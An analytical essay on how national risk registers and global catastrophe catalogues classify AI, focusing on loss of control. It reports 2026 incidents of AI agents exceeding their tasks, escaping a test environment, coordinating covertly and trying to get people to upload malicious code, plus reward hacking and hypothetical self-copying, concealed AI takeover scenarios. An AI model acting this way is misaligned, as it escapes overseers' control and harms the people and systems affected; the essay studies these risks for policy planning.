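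The next month an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026) that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis did not say whether the next edition would include these scenarios, and he did not describe them or estimate their likelihood. In March, when asked how departments coordinate their preparations for such scenarios, Narayan (2026) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that many experts take the possibility seriously.

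The UK has put loss of control on a register, but not the one it publishes for emergency planners. There are decent reasons for this. The science department knows the subject best, and a detailed scenario might help an attacker. The government also keeps some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register, so the classified assessment may contain a loss-of-control scenario. Local resilience forums, which bring together police, councils and other emergency services, have access to the classified version.

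Most private companies do not see the science department's AI scenarios, although they run much of what an AI incident would disrupt. A water company can read the register's cyberattack scenario and check whether its pumps would work without the network. But the company has no scenario for an AI agent that gets into the same network without anyone having ordered an attack. If the department's scenarios are good enough to guide officials, a shortened public version would probably be useful to the company too.

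### Three cases for the acute and chronic labels

The UK defines acute risks as "discrete, time bound events" that require a sudden emergency response, and chronic risks as continuous challenges that gradually erode the economy, security or way of life. These definitions fit some AI dangers better than others.

If criminals used AI agents to break into the control systems of a regional power grid and caused a blackout within an hour, the event would clearly be acute. The register has covered cyberattacks on electricity infrastructure for years, and engineers would begin to restore power in much the same way whether or not the attackers had used AI. Milder AI-assisted attacks may already be happening. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before (The Straits Times, *Britain’s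 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

The method becomes harder to apply if no person ordered the attack. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute all reported incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned tasks. According to Narayan's statement to Parliament, one agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment, and some reached real-world systems they were not supposed to enter. An official scoring a serious incident of this kind would first have to decide whether it was malicious. If so, the scenario gets the two-year period and an analysis of the attacker's intent, though there is no human attacker. If it counts as an accident, it gets the five-year period and a search for past data, which is scarce.

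**Slow dependence.** In the second case, hospitals, banks and councils hand more and more of their work to AI over ten years, and the staff who know how to do it unaided retire. Nobody could name the day this became dangerous. Such dependence fits the definition of a chronic risk well, and the *Chronic Risks Analysis* has related entries on reliance on digital platforms and dominance by a few technology companies. Two companies, for example, controlled 70–90% of the UK's cloud computing market in 2023.

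Dependence can also end in a sudden failure, and the UK now has an acute entry for something close to that. Infosecurity Magazine describes a digital outage that stops communications, emergency services, transport and border control. Its likelihood ranges from 1% to more than 25%, and its impact from moderate to catastrophic. Splitting the risk between two documents makes sense here, because one describes the growing weakness and the other describes the sudden disaster it could cause. The split fails only if no such disaster occurs, since people could gradually lose the ability to steer their own institutions without an outage, and that danger would never receive a score.

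The third case is a hidden build-up. An AI system used inside many organisations gains access, copies itself and conceals what it is doing for two years. Then it acts, and people find that they can't shut it down. Neither definition fits those two years, because there is no emergency to respond to and no visible erosion. Once the system acts, the event is acute in every sense, except that it would not be "time bound" if it were permanent.

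The register already lists reservoir and dam collapse as an acute risk, even though water can wear away the inside of a dam for years before anyone notices. Officials write a scenario for the day of the collapse and rely on inspections to catch the damage earlier. A hidden build-up is therefore no reason to leave loss of control over AI out of the register. The comparison is weaker for prevention, because engineers know what a leaking dam looks like. For AI, by contrast, the AI Security Institute has warned, according to the Straits Times, that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

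The five-year limit can also hide a growing risk. If a department put the chance of a loss of control at 0.5% within five years and 10% within fifteen, the register would give the risk a 2 for likelihood, lower than for a pandemic. These figures are invented, but a pattern like this is plausible for a technology that keeps improving. If the necessary research takes ten years, a department that waited for the score to rise would start too late. A longer period for growing acute risks would help, as would a second score for the more distant future.

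The rule about unlikely variations concerns how officials choose between versions of one risk. It does not bar unlikely risks, and the likelihood scale has a band for anything below 0.2%. Officials could still reply that they exclude highly unlikely scenarios on purpose, since a register that included every conceivable disaster would be useless to planners, and the House of Lords Library describes the likelihood and seriousness of a loss of control as uncertain. This objection is fair for a scenario in which a superintelligence takes over the world next year, but weaker for a smaller one, such as agents that escape from a company's test environment and disrupt hospitals for a week.

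The summer incidents are limited evidence for even the smaller scenario. In one, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels nobody had intended to give them. In others, agents tried to persuade real people to act in the outside world, such as by uploading malicious code. But all of this happened during testing or development, some of it with safeguards deliberately reduced, and some of the agents had been told they were in a simulation. Narayan said that standard security measures and thorough monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. They show that agents can get out of a poorly secured test, but are much weaker evidence about whether a more capable system could hide for two years from people looking for it.

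The government's plans now treat such events as emergencies. Narayan's September statement described £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that a major incident of this kind could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It named loss of control as a risk that a bill on cyber security might address, and proposed ways to report near misses. A danger that could spread faster than other major incidents is acute by the UK's definition. AI as a whole can reasonably stay on the chronic list, but loss of control should have a scenario in the register.

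### The influenza scenario

Writing the wrong scenario can also do harm, as the UK learned from Covid-19. The government had long ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks to the country, but every edition of the register before 2023 used an influenza-like illness as the reasonable worst-case scenario.

Officials justified this choice by arguing that any new respiratory disease is likely to share important features with influenza: it spreads quickly between people in close contact, it travels, and there are few easy countermeasures at the start. They assumed that a plan for influenza would therefore overlap considerably with a plan for other diseases of this type.

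The overlap was too small. The UK had stockpiled antiviral drugs for influenza, which were no use against a coronavirus. Its plans were mostly about coping with an unstoppable outbreak and included little on mass testing, contact tracing or lockdowns. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, and the UK government has accepted that it "was not as prepared as it should have been". Influenza was a reasonable example of the hazard, but it was a mistake to base almost the whole plan on it.

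The government has since begun writing variations of a scenario where they would require different planning, and its approach to pandemics covers all five routes by which diseases spread. The 2026 register includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet, with a 5–25% chance of occurring within five years. Planners can prepare for an unknown disease by drawing on what they know about others, but loss of control of AI is harder to plan for because it has no familiar counterparts.

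The government still relies on the assumption about overlap, but in another form. It plans for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or power cuts, and develops general capabilities that it can use whatever the cause. For example, a backup generator works just as well whether a storm, a criminal or a rogue AI agent caused the blackout. This approach is usually a good idea, and it is the best argument for doing without an AI scenario.

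Responders need more than generators, though. Suppose the first official AI scenario describes a criminal gang using a model to attack hospitals. Planners would sensibly work out how to trace the gang, block its payments and use AI tools to find and repair the damage. If the attacker were an AI system acting on its own, there might be no gang to trace, and the repair tools could be copies of the same model. Hospitals might then have to switch them off just when they needed them most. The UK is already expanding its use of frontier AI in cyber defence, after two pilots helped find and fix more than a thousand potential weaknesses in government systems. That work is worth doing, but as defenders come to rely on AI, at least one version of the scenario should require them to manage without it.

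## AI in catalogues of global catastrophes

AI appears in most catalogues that cover only disasters that could set back the whole world, although the UN hazard list leaves it out and the UK keeps it apart from emergencies. Unprecedented hazards are easier to include in these global catalogues because they don't need a code for recording losses or a ministry to manage them. However, the meaning of "AI" varies between catalogues. In one it is a future machine, listed beside nanotechnology, and in another it is software that already advises military commanders.

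### The Global Challenges Foundation's lists

The Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* appeared in February 2015. The foundation, which László Szombatfalvy set up in 2012, publishes on global threats to encourage countries to cooperate against them. Dennis Pamlin of the foundation and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute wrote the catalogue after reviewing the literature and holding workshops in Oxford and at the London office of the insurer Munich Re. They sorted the twelve risks into four groups:

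- Current risks: extreme climate change, nuclear war, ecological catastrophe, global pandemic and global system collapse
- Exogenic risks, which start outside human society: major asteroid impact and super-volcano
- Emerging risks: synthetic biology, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence and "unknown consequences"
- Global policy risk: future bad global governance

Pamlin and Armstrong's list includes AI in the form of an extremely intelligent future machine, not the software of 2015, so it includes a danger that had never done any harm. It goes further by including "unknown consequences", a category for dangers nobody has identified, much like "disease X" in the UK register.

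The catalogue excluded a risk for any of three reasons. Its impact might be too limited, as with tsunamis, another entry might already cover it, or there might be nothing useful to do about it, as with a nearby gamma-ray burst. The last rule resembles the UN working group's requirement that measures be available. It evidently did not exclude superintelligence, which might still fail to meet the UN requirement.

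Pamlin and Armstrong argue for a new category of risks with "infinite impact", where the worst outcome is the end of civilisation or even of all human life. They trace the idea to the Manhattan Project, where Edward Teller's rough calculations suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the project, halted it while physicists checked. Their report, LA-602, concluded that Teller was wrong but called further work "highly desirable". The physicists had no past nuclear explosions to count, but they had a theory that applied to the question, which nobody yet has for superintelligence.

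The word "infinite" conveys the stakes but makes risks harder to compare. If risk is probability multiplied by magnitude, any risk of infinite magnitude is itself infinite, whether its probability is one in ten or one in a billion. A government with a limited budget would have no reason to spend more on the more probable risk. Pamlin and Armstrong reduced this problem by offering rough probabilities, which they called placeholders. They also accepted that none of the twelve risks was likely to have an infinite impact directly, and that some physically could not, but they claimed that each could destabilise societies and ecosystems so badly that total collapse might follow.

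The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) still gave AI its own chapter, but synthetic biology and nanotechnology had lost the chapters they had five years earlier. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) treats AI more narrowly. Its introduction names "the military use of artificial intelligence" among the man-made risks, and the AI chapter, by the political scientist Denise Garcia (2026), covers only military decision-making.

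Garcia is mainly concerned with decision support systems, which analyse intelligence and recommend actions to commanders. Several countries already use them. When one country speeds up its decisions this way, its rivals feel pressure to do the same, and everyone has less time to think. In a crisis, a commander may act on a recommendation that slower analysis would have shown to be wrong, or one that an enemy had manipulated by feeding the system false data. Garcia considers nuclear command the gravest case. AI could raise false alarms in early-warning systems. It could also weaken each side's confidence that it could retaliate after a first strike, and nuclear deterrence depends on that confidence.

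Garcia makes a good case that the technology is in use and poorly governed. UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding agreement since 2017, and the voluntary declaration that more than 50 states endorsed has no penalties. But Garcia gives no example of an AI recommendation starting or widening a war, does not estimate how likely that is, and does not discuss superintelligence.

The foundation's AI entry became more modest between 2015 and 2026, while AI became far more capable. This doesn't show that the foundation now thinks superintelligence is unlikely, since a body that exists to promote international cooperation has good reason to choose a danger that governments already negotiate about. But someone who read only the 2026 edition would learn nothing about superintelligence, which was the reason for including AI in 2015.

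### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

In December 2022 the US Congress passed a law that requires the government to assess global catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal emergency agency, must do this in coordination with officials from NASA, the Treasury, the armed forces and many other bodies. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years.

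The law defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", and sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses. It limits existential risk to human extinction, so it would exclude a permanent worldwide tyranny, though that could presumably count as a global catastrophe.

The law's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from "the use and development of emerging technologies". AI is not named among them. When the Department of Homeland Security and FEMA commissioned the assessment from RAND, a research organisation, they asked it to focus on AI along with the five named hazards. RAND gave AI a chapter and put synthetic biology under pandemics.

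Congress required the report to include expert estimates of the cumulative risk over the next 30 years, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten, and a comprehensive list of possible threats, "including even those that may have very low likelihood". UK officials, by contrast, set aside highly unlikely variations when they write a scenario. The weakness of the American law is that the second report is not due until late 2033, which is far too late given how quickly AI changes.

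### RAND's framework

RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), is the most thorough official comparison of AI with other global hazards, though its findings do not necessarily reflect the Department of Homeland Security's official opinion. Willis and colleagues reviewed unclassified literature and did not run a survey or build a model, so the quality of their AI chapter was limited by the research published by early 2024.

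They put the same questions to each hazard: how it could cause a catastrophe, what the effects would be, how the risk might change, what people could do about it, and how good the evidence is. They considered four kinds of effect:

- Mortality, on a scale from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more"
- Ecosystem instability
- Societal instability, meaning disruption of the economy and government
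- Reduced human capability, meaning a loss of such things as health or control over one's surroundings

The last two matter most for AI. Willis and colleagues argue that an event could kill few people and still be a catastrophe if it brought civil society to a halt. They also count slow harms, giving the example of the steady integration of AI into critical infrastructure, which might cause civilisation to collapse over a long period. The UK would call that a chronic risk and leave it unscored, whereas Willis and colleagues include it in the same assessment as an asteroid strike.

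Willis and colleagues thought the evidence too thin and the hazards too different from one another to organise the comparison around probabilities. The law calls for a single figure for cumulative risk over 30 years, but they give none in the report's summary and rate their confidence instead. They are highly confident that humanity could recover from a lesser disaster but not from extinction, and have little confidence in anyone's understanding of how a catastrophe would lead to collapse or extinction. They warn that low confidence does not mean low probability.

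### What RAND found about AI

In this assessment, "AI" means computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising speech, solving problems and making decisions at or near the human level. Willis and colleagues consider it "fundamentally different" from the other five hazards because, unlike an asteroid or a virus, it can do physical harm only through something else. They compare AI to petrol on a fire because it makes other dangers worse, especially those that depend on human decisions.

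Advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe in two ways. Malicious people could use it to do so, or it could influence an important system in ways that conflict with what people want. Willis and colleagues illustrate the second with well-documented faults. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp a ball and had a person reward it whenever it seemed to succeed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp to the observer. Other researchers fooled the vision system of a self-driving car by putting stickers on a stop sign. Some facial-analysis programs misclassified up to 35.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. These cases show that AI can pursue the wrong goal and can fail when conditions change or someone deceives it, but they provide little evidence about whether such failures could grow into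 a worldwide disaster.

Willis and colleagues think an AI system launching a weapon by itself is the least likely way for AI to cause nuclear war. They think it more likely that a decision support system would wrongly report an incoming attack and a leader would order retaliation. Garcia has a very similar concern, so the two catalogues agree on the mechanism, even though one covers AI as a whole and the other only its military use.

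The main evidence cited for pandemics is an experiment in which scientists took a model for discovering medicines and rewarded it for toxicity instead. It generated 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. That is alarming, but poisons do not spread from person to person, and someone would still have to make them, which Willis and colleagues stress is difficult.

The evidence on economic disruption is thinner still. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost 440 million dollars in a day because of a fault in its new software. Bostrom and Cirkovic treated a loss of 10 trillion dollars, about 23,000 times as much, as a clear global catastrophe. Willis and colleagues conclude that whether a disruption of this kind becomes catastrophic depends more on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are than on any revolutionary ability of AI.

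They also assess environmental damage and think AI is about as likely as people to cause a global catastrophe that way, "which seems high as it is". Overall, they find too little evidence to suggest that AI's effects on other dangers would lead to a global catastrophe within the period they studied.

### RAND on loss of control

Willis and colleagues are most sceptical about what they call global human disempowerment, in which a "supercapable" AI takes power away from people. They consider its likelihood over a hundred years unknowable, and find "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur" over 30 years. They add that it is unclear how such a system would cause a catastrophe even if people lost control of it, and that the proposed scenarios remain thought exercises.

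The 30-year judgement has weak support. The chapter cites an article on AI consciousness and a paper on whether sudden leaps in models' abilities are a mirage. But a system does not need to be conscious to escape control, and abilities that improve smoothly can still improve a great deal. A judgement that rules something out for three decades should rest on an argument that progress will stop or that control will remain easy. The chapter notes that researchers disagree about whether progress will continue, but that disagreement is a reason to be uncertain about the next 30 years.

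The chapter is also out of date. It describes existing AI as "narrow", with outputs that matter in a single domain such as image classification. This already described the best chatbots poorly in 2024, and it does not fit the agents that broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. Those incidents fall far short of human disempowerment, but they mean the early steps of a loss-of-control scenario are no longer purely hypothetical.

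Writers on superintelligence have often been vague about how an uncontrolled AI would cause worldwide harm. The chapter offers a partial answer. If AI could help a terrorist design a pathogen or help an attacker shut down a power grid, an AI system beyond human control might use the same means. It would face the same practical obstacles, including the need for a laboratory and someone to work in it, so this does not show that it would succeed.

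RAND's treatment of preparedness is harder to defend. Its table of possible measures includes safer design, a pause in development, human oversight of important decisions and the ability to undo changes to a system. But the table marks "enhance response and recovery" as "not applicable" to AI, because there are too many undefined ways in which a catastrophe could unfold. Yet Willis and colleagues believe AI does its harm mainly through wars, pandemics and infrastructure failures. They recommend stockpiling food and medicine for nuclear war and developing medical treatments faster for pandemics, measures that would work just as well if AI had helped to cause the disaster.

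The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) similarly describes AI as changing the speed, scale, complexity and interaction of existing risks.

### The six hazards compared

RAND's findings on likelihood, evidence and the coming decade are easiest to see side by side.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Next ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
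| Asteroid or comet impact | Global devastation about once in 10 million years | Geological record and telescope observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur; gaps on timing and global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to above 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Increasing |
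| Severe pandemic | No single estimate | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for accidents and engineered pathogens | Increasing |

The best-measured hazards are very unlikely. At the rates in the table, the chance of a supervolcanic eruption in the law's 30-year period is about 0.2%, and the chance of an asteroid impact that devastates the world is about three in a million. There is no agreed probability for an AI catastrophe or nuclear war. A planner who funded only hazards with good estimates would spend the whole budget on volcanoes and asteroids, which RAND does not expect to become more dangerous.

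Human activity explains most of the changes in the last column. Countries are building more nuclear weapons while relations between them worsen, and greenhouse gases continue to accumulate. Biotechnology makes it easier to create a dangerous pathogen but also speeds up vaccine development. Asteroid risk may fall because astronomers are getting better at finding and deflecting objects.

The report is not quite consistent about AI. In the AI chapter, Willis and colleagues expect the risk to grow as systems become more capable and more widely used, and a table in the final chapter calls it "increasing". But the text beside that table says the uncertainties are too large to determine the change "with any confidence". They probably mean that the risk will increase, but that they cannot say by how much. They also expect AI to reduce some other risks, for instance by helping scientists develop vaccines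 or detect asteroids.

One catalogue plots the hazards on a chart by the quality of the evidence and the geographic extent of the harm. AI appears on it twice, once as "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning AGI whose goals conflict with people's, and once as "AI's effects on existing risks". Separate entries are better than a single one because planners can address a faulty decision support system now, whatever the truth about superintelligence.

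### What the US government did next

The assessment is a first step under the law. The U.S. Code also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to add an annex to each federal emergency plan with a strategy for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and a report to Congress must follow within another year. But the law sets no deadline for the annex, so the clock for the later deadlines may never start. There is no obvious public record of the annex, the exercise or the report.

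The government's audit office, GAO, reports that more than 4,300 employees left FEMA in the 2025 fiscal year, 55% more than the year before, and that the agency rescinded its strategic plan in 2025. GAO does not connect these losses with the 2022 law, but they probably made it harder for FEMA to carry out the law.

The missing annex matters for AI in particular. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces are too busy to help much, but they do not have to assume a cause. Such a plan would therefore fill much of the gap that RAND marked "not applicable".

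Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a later bipartisan bill in Congress that aims at prevention. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm". The sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models autonomously hacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone intending it. The bill would not carry out the remaining steps of the 2022 law.

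### Opinion surveys and the Doomsday Clock

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, ranks global risks by survey. More than 1,300 people responded to the survey for its *Global Risks Report 2026*. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years, near the bottom of the list, and fifth over the next ten.

Survey respondents rated how severe each risk would be, on a scale from 1 to 7, not how probable it is, so the results are not a forecast that an AI catastrophe is unlikely soon and likely within a decade. The AI entry is also extremely broad, so a respondent who expects job losses and one who expects human extinction can both give it a high score.

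The ranking also doesn't show how much respondents disagreed. If half of them gave AI a 7 and half gave it a 1, it would average 4, the same as a risk that everybody rated 4. AI could also climb the ranking without any change in its own score if respondents became less worried about other risks. And the Forum's threshold for a global risk is low for a catalogue of catastrophes. Willis and colleagues quote its 2023 definition, which covers any event that would harm "a significant proportion" of the world's GDP, population or natural resources. The ranking is useful evidence of what influential people worry about and when they expect it to be most severe.

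The UN's *Global Risk Report*, published in 2025, also uses a survey. More than 1,100 people in 136 countries judged the importance of 28 risks and how well international institutions were prepared for them. Asking about preparedness is an improvement, since a serious danger that institutions already manage may need less new effort than a smaller one they have ignored. But the answers are still perceptions, and the respondents cannot all have known much about all 28 risks.

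A small expert board at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. In January 2026 the board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest it has ever been. It gave AI as one reason, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. Its concerns about AI were mostly military use and disinformation. The board has no formula for converting probabilities into seconds, so nobody can say how much of the four-second change was due to AI. The clock is very effective at getting public attention but is of little use for comparing hazards.

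Other lists depend on the judgement of a single firm. The Eurasia Group's *Top Risks 2026*, for example, is based on "in-house geopolitical expertise", according to a comparison of risk reports by the World Academy of Art and Science. The Eurasia Group sees the United States as the main source of global risk in 2026 and the lack of AI governance as a major danger.

### Why the catalogues differ

The table includes the UN and UK lists for comparison.

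| Catalogue | Remit | Time horizon | Method | What "AI" means | Past events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2015 | Threats to civilisation | Long term | Literature review and workshops | Future machines of extreme intelligence | Not required |
| Global Challenges Foundation, 2026 | Threats that need international cooperation | Present and near future | Specialist's essay | Military decision-making | Not required |
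| Willis and colleagues, 2024 | US planning for global catastrophe | 10 and 30 years | Literature review | Present systems and possible AGI | Not required, but affect the rating of evidence |
| World Economic Forum, 2026 | Leaders' concerns | 2 and 10 years | Opinion survey | Any adverse outcome | Not required |
| Doomsday Clock, 2026 | Public warning | Not stated | Expert board | Mainly military use and disinformation | Not required |
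| UN hazard list, 2025 | Common names and loss records | Not stated | Expert working groups | No entry | Not required, but influenced some choices |
| UK chronic risks, 2025 | Long-term national policy | Years to decades | Literature review and workshops | Harms from frontier models | Not required |

Time horizon has a large effect on how catalogues treat AI. The best evidence is the World Economic Forum's survey, in which the same people rated the same entry by the same method, and AI moved 25 places when the period changed from two years to ten. Similarly, RAND calls the risk of disempowerment "unknowable" over a century but finds no compelling evidence for it over 30 years. A catalogue that looks only a few years ahead will tend to describe present AI, whatever its compilers think about superintelligence.

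A catalogue's remit probably matters even more, because it determines which questions its authors ask. RAND considered AI because the government asked it to, under a law that names emerging technologies, while the UN working group wanted hazards that an official could define and record. Garcia wrote for a foundation that promotes cooperation between states, and chose a problem that states could negotiate about. None of these choices required a view on whether superintelligence is possible. The number of catalogues that include AI and its absence from the UN list are therefore poor evidence of how dangerous it is.

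A catalogue's method affects how much a reader can learn from its entries. A literature review shows where the evidence is thin, but it has the same gaps as the published research. A survey is quicker to update and can reach people in many countries, but it does not show whether their answers are right.

None of these catalogues formally requires that a hazard has already caused a disaster. The lack of a precedent matters more when governments decide how to respond to a listed hazard. Willis and colleagues recommend that governments plan for a catastrophic risk when adequate evidence supports the assessment, and fund research to reduce the uncertainty about the rest. For AI, that mostly means research. This is reasonable if the research can produce an answer before the danger arrives, but the first good evidence might be the appearance of a superintelligence.

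## Hazard, amplifier or underlying driver

An editor who decides to put AI in a catalogue still has to decide what the entry describes. The Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list treated an extremely intelligent machine as a danger in its own right, whereas RAND mostly treated AI as something that makes other dangers worse. AI can enter a catalogue in any of these roles:

- As a hazard, the AI system itself causes the harm.
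- As an amplifier, AI makes another hazard more likely or more harmful, such as a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen or a nuclear crisis.
- As an underlying driver, AI leaves people more exposed or vulnerable, or less able to cope, whatever hazard strikes them.

A rough test is to imagine the same event without AI. If the event could not happen, AI was the hazard. If it could still happen but would be rarer or milder, AI was an amplifier. If it would be just as likely and as strong, but people would handle it better, AI was a driver.

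Few authors separate the roles this way. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) borrows the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. The term covers anything that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one, so it combines amplifiers with drivers. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) calls AI a "risk driver" but uses the same term for natural disasters. UNDRR's definition of "underlying disaster risk drivers" is close to the one above, but its examples include pandemics, while the UN hazard list includes infectious diseases such as cholera. Treating disease as both a driver and a hazard isn't necessarily a mistake, because a pandemic kills people directly and also leaves hospitals less able to respond to an earthquake. AI can have several roles too, so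 an editor has to state which one an entry is about.

### A clear and a disputed example of each role

AI is clearly the hazard when a system's output injures people without any attacker or other disaster. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mention a model that recommends drug doses. Corrupting 8% of its training data could change the dose by more than 75% for half the patients. If a hospital trained such a model on bad records and followed its advice, the model would be the source of any resulting injuries.

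A superintelligence that escapes control is the disputed example. Some people doubt that anyone will ever build one. Others might accept the possibility but call it an amplifier, following RAND's reasoning that AI needs something else to do physical harm. That need is a poor reason to leave it out of a catalogue. An arsonist also needs something to start a fire with, and arson is still classified separately. An editor can add the entry without first settling the harder question of whether an AI's own agency would make it a new category of hazard.

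Cyberattacks are a clear example of AI as an amplifier. Criminals and hostile states were breaking into networks long before they had AI. Their intent has not changed, but AI speeds up the steps of an attack, from scouting the target to writing the code that exploits a flaw, as the Federation of American Scientists describes.

Engineered pathogens are a disputed example, mostly because nobody knows how large AI's effect is. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists. The median specialist put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if large language models gained several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates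 that the annual chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI increased the share of science and engineering graduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack. That would mean 12,000 more expected deaths a year.

Both estimates depend on whether AI gives people the relevant abilities in practice. The company Active Site tested part of this in a randomised trial of whether access to language models improved people's laboratory skills. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results. They also thought that an outbreak would be only twice as likely if a future trial found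 a fivefold improvement from AI, which suggests that a lack of laboratory skill is not the only barrier to starting an epidemic.

AI would clearly be a driver if a flood cut off a city's electricity and its hospital staff no longer knew how to sort emergency patients without an AI system. More patients would die because of this dependence, although AI had not made the flood more likely or more severe.

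Misinformation is a disputed example. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that the response to a pandemic depends on public trust, because people must agree to quarantine, wear masks and get vaccinated. They blame much of the spread of Covid-19 conspiracy theories on social media, where algorithms choose what people see. This is plausible, but people also spread false rumours about diseases without algorithms, and the paper does not measure how much of the damage AI caused.

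### Sorting catastrophes by what fails

One way around this argument is to classify a catastrophe by how it unfolds instead of by what started it. *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) classifies risks by which critical system is harmed, how the harm spreads across the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond a certain limit could significantly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. In the paper's example of an asteroid impact, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, which causes the food system to fail. People fail to prevent this because they lack the technology to deflect the asteroid.

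Avin and colleagues arrange critical systems in seven groups, from physical systems and living cells up to ecosystems and "sociotechnological" systems such as utilities and health care. They divide the mechanisms of spread into natural processes on a global scale, networks that people have built, and replicators (things that copy themselves). Prevention can fail at the level of individuals, relations between people, institutions, or beyond any single institution.

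The eight scenarios run through the scheme include "weaponised artificial intelligence" but not an AI system that acts on its own. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, copies itself into the computers of electricity companies in many countries, and shuts down their equipment.

- The critical system is the electricity supply, and then the water, food and health systems that need it.
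- The harm spreads through computer networks, and the agent is also a replicator. Avin and colleagues describe something very similar, a cyberattack that a computer worm carries from one system to the next.
- Prevention fails at several levels. An engineer ignores a strange entry in a log, the company has not isolated its tests properly, the electricity companies have no manual controls, and governments have no agreed way to warn each other.

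If a criminal gang sends the software instead, the critical system and the spread stay the same, and only some of the prevention failures change. Manual controls would help in both cases, so an electricity company can install them without deciding whether AI is a hazard or an amplifier. Avin and colleagues make the same point about asteroids, supervolcanoes and nuclear war. All three could block sunlight for years, so ways of producing food without it would be useful after any of them.

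The scheme also draws attention to institutions. Before the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese authorities that supervised the nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. A ministry that both promoted and regulated AI would have the same conflict of interest.

But the scheme is less useful for prevention, because it leaves out who or what began the event, and stopping a gang takes different work from securing a test environment. It also fits some catastrophes badly. If a government used AI surveillance to stay in power forever, the result could be an existential catastrophe even if everyone stayed fed and healthy and no critical system obviously failed.

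### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The electricity case is a sudden event. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that most writing on existential risk from AI assumes a similarly sudden event, and distinguishes two types of catastrophe. One type, a decisive catastrophe, is an abrupt, large-scale event that leads to extinction or permanent decline. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes over computers to do the job better, becomes more capable, takes over more of them, and removes the people who might switch it off.

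In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. It involves many AI systems, none of which needs to be superintelligent. The damage starts in particular parts of the economy or politics and spreads to others, sometimes with partial recoveries, whereas the paperclip machine can reach everything and nothing slows it down.

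Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Nobody can reliably distinguish real recordings from fakes. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into networked household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Financial markets collapse, riots follow, people don't believe official announcements, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

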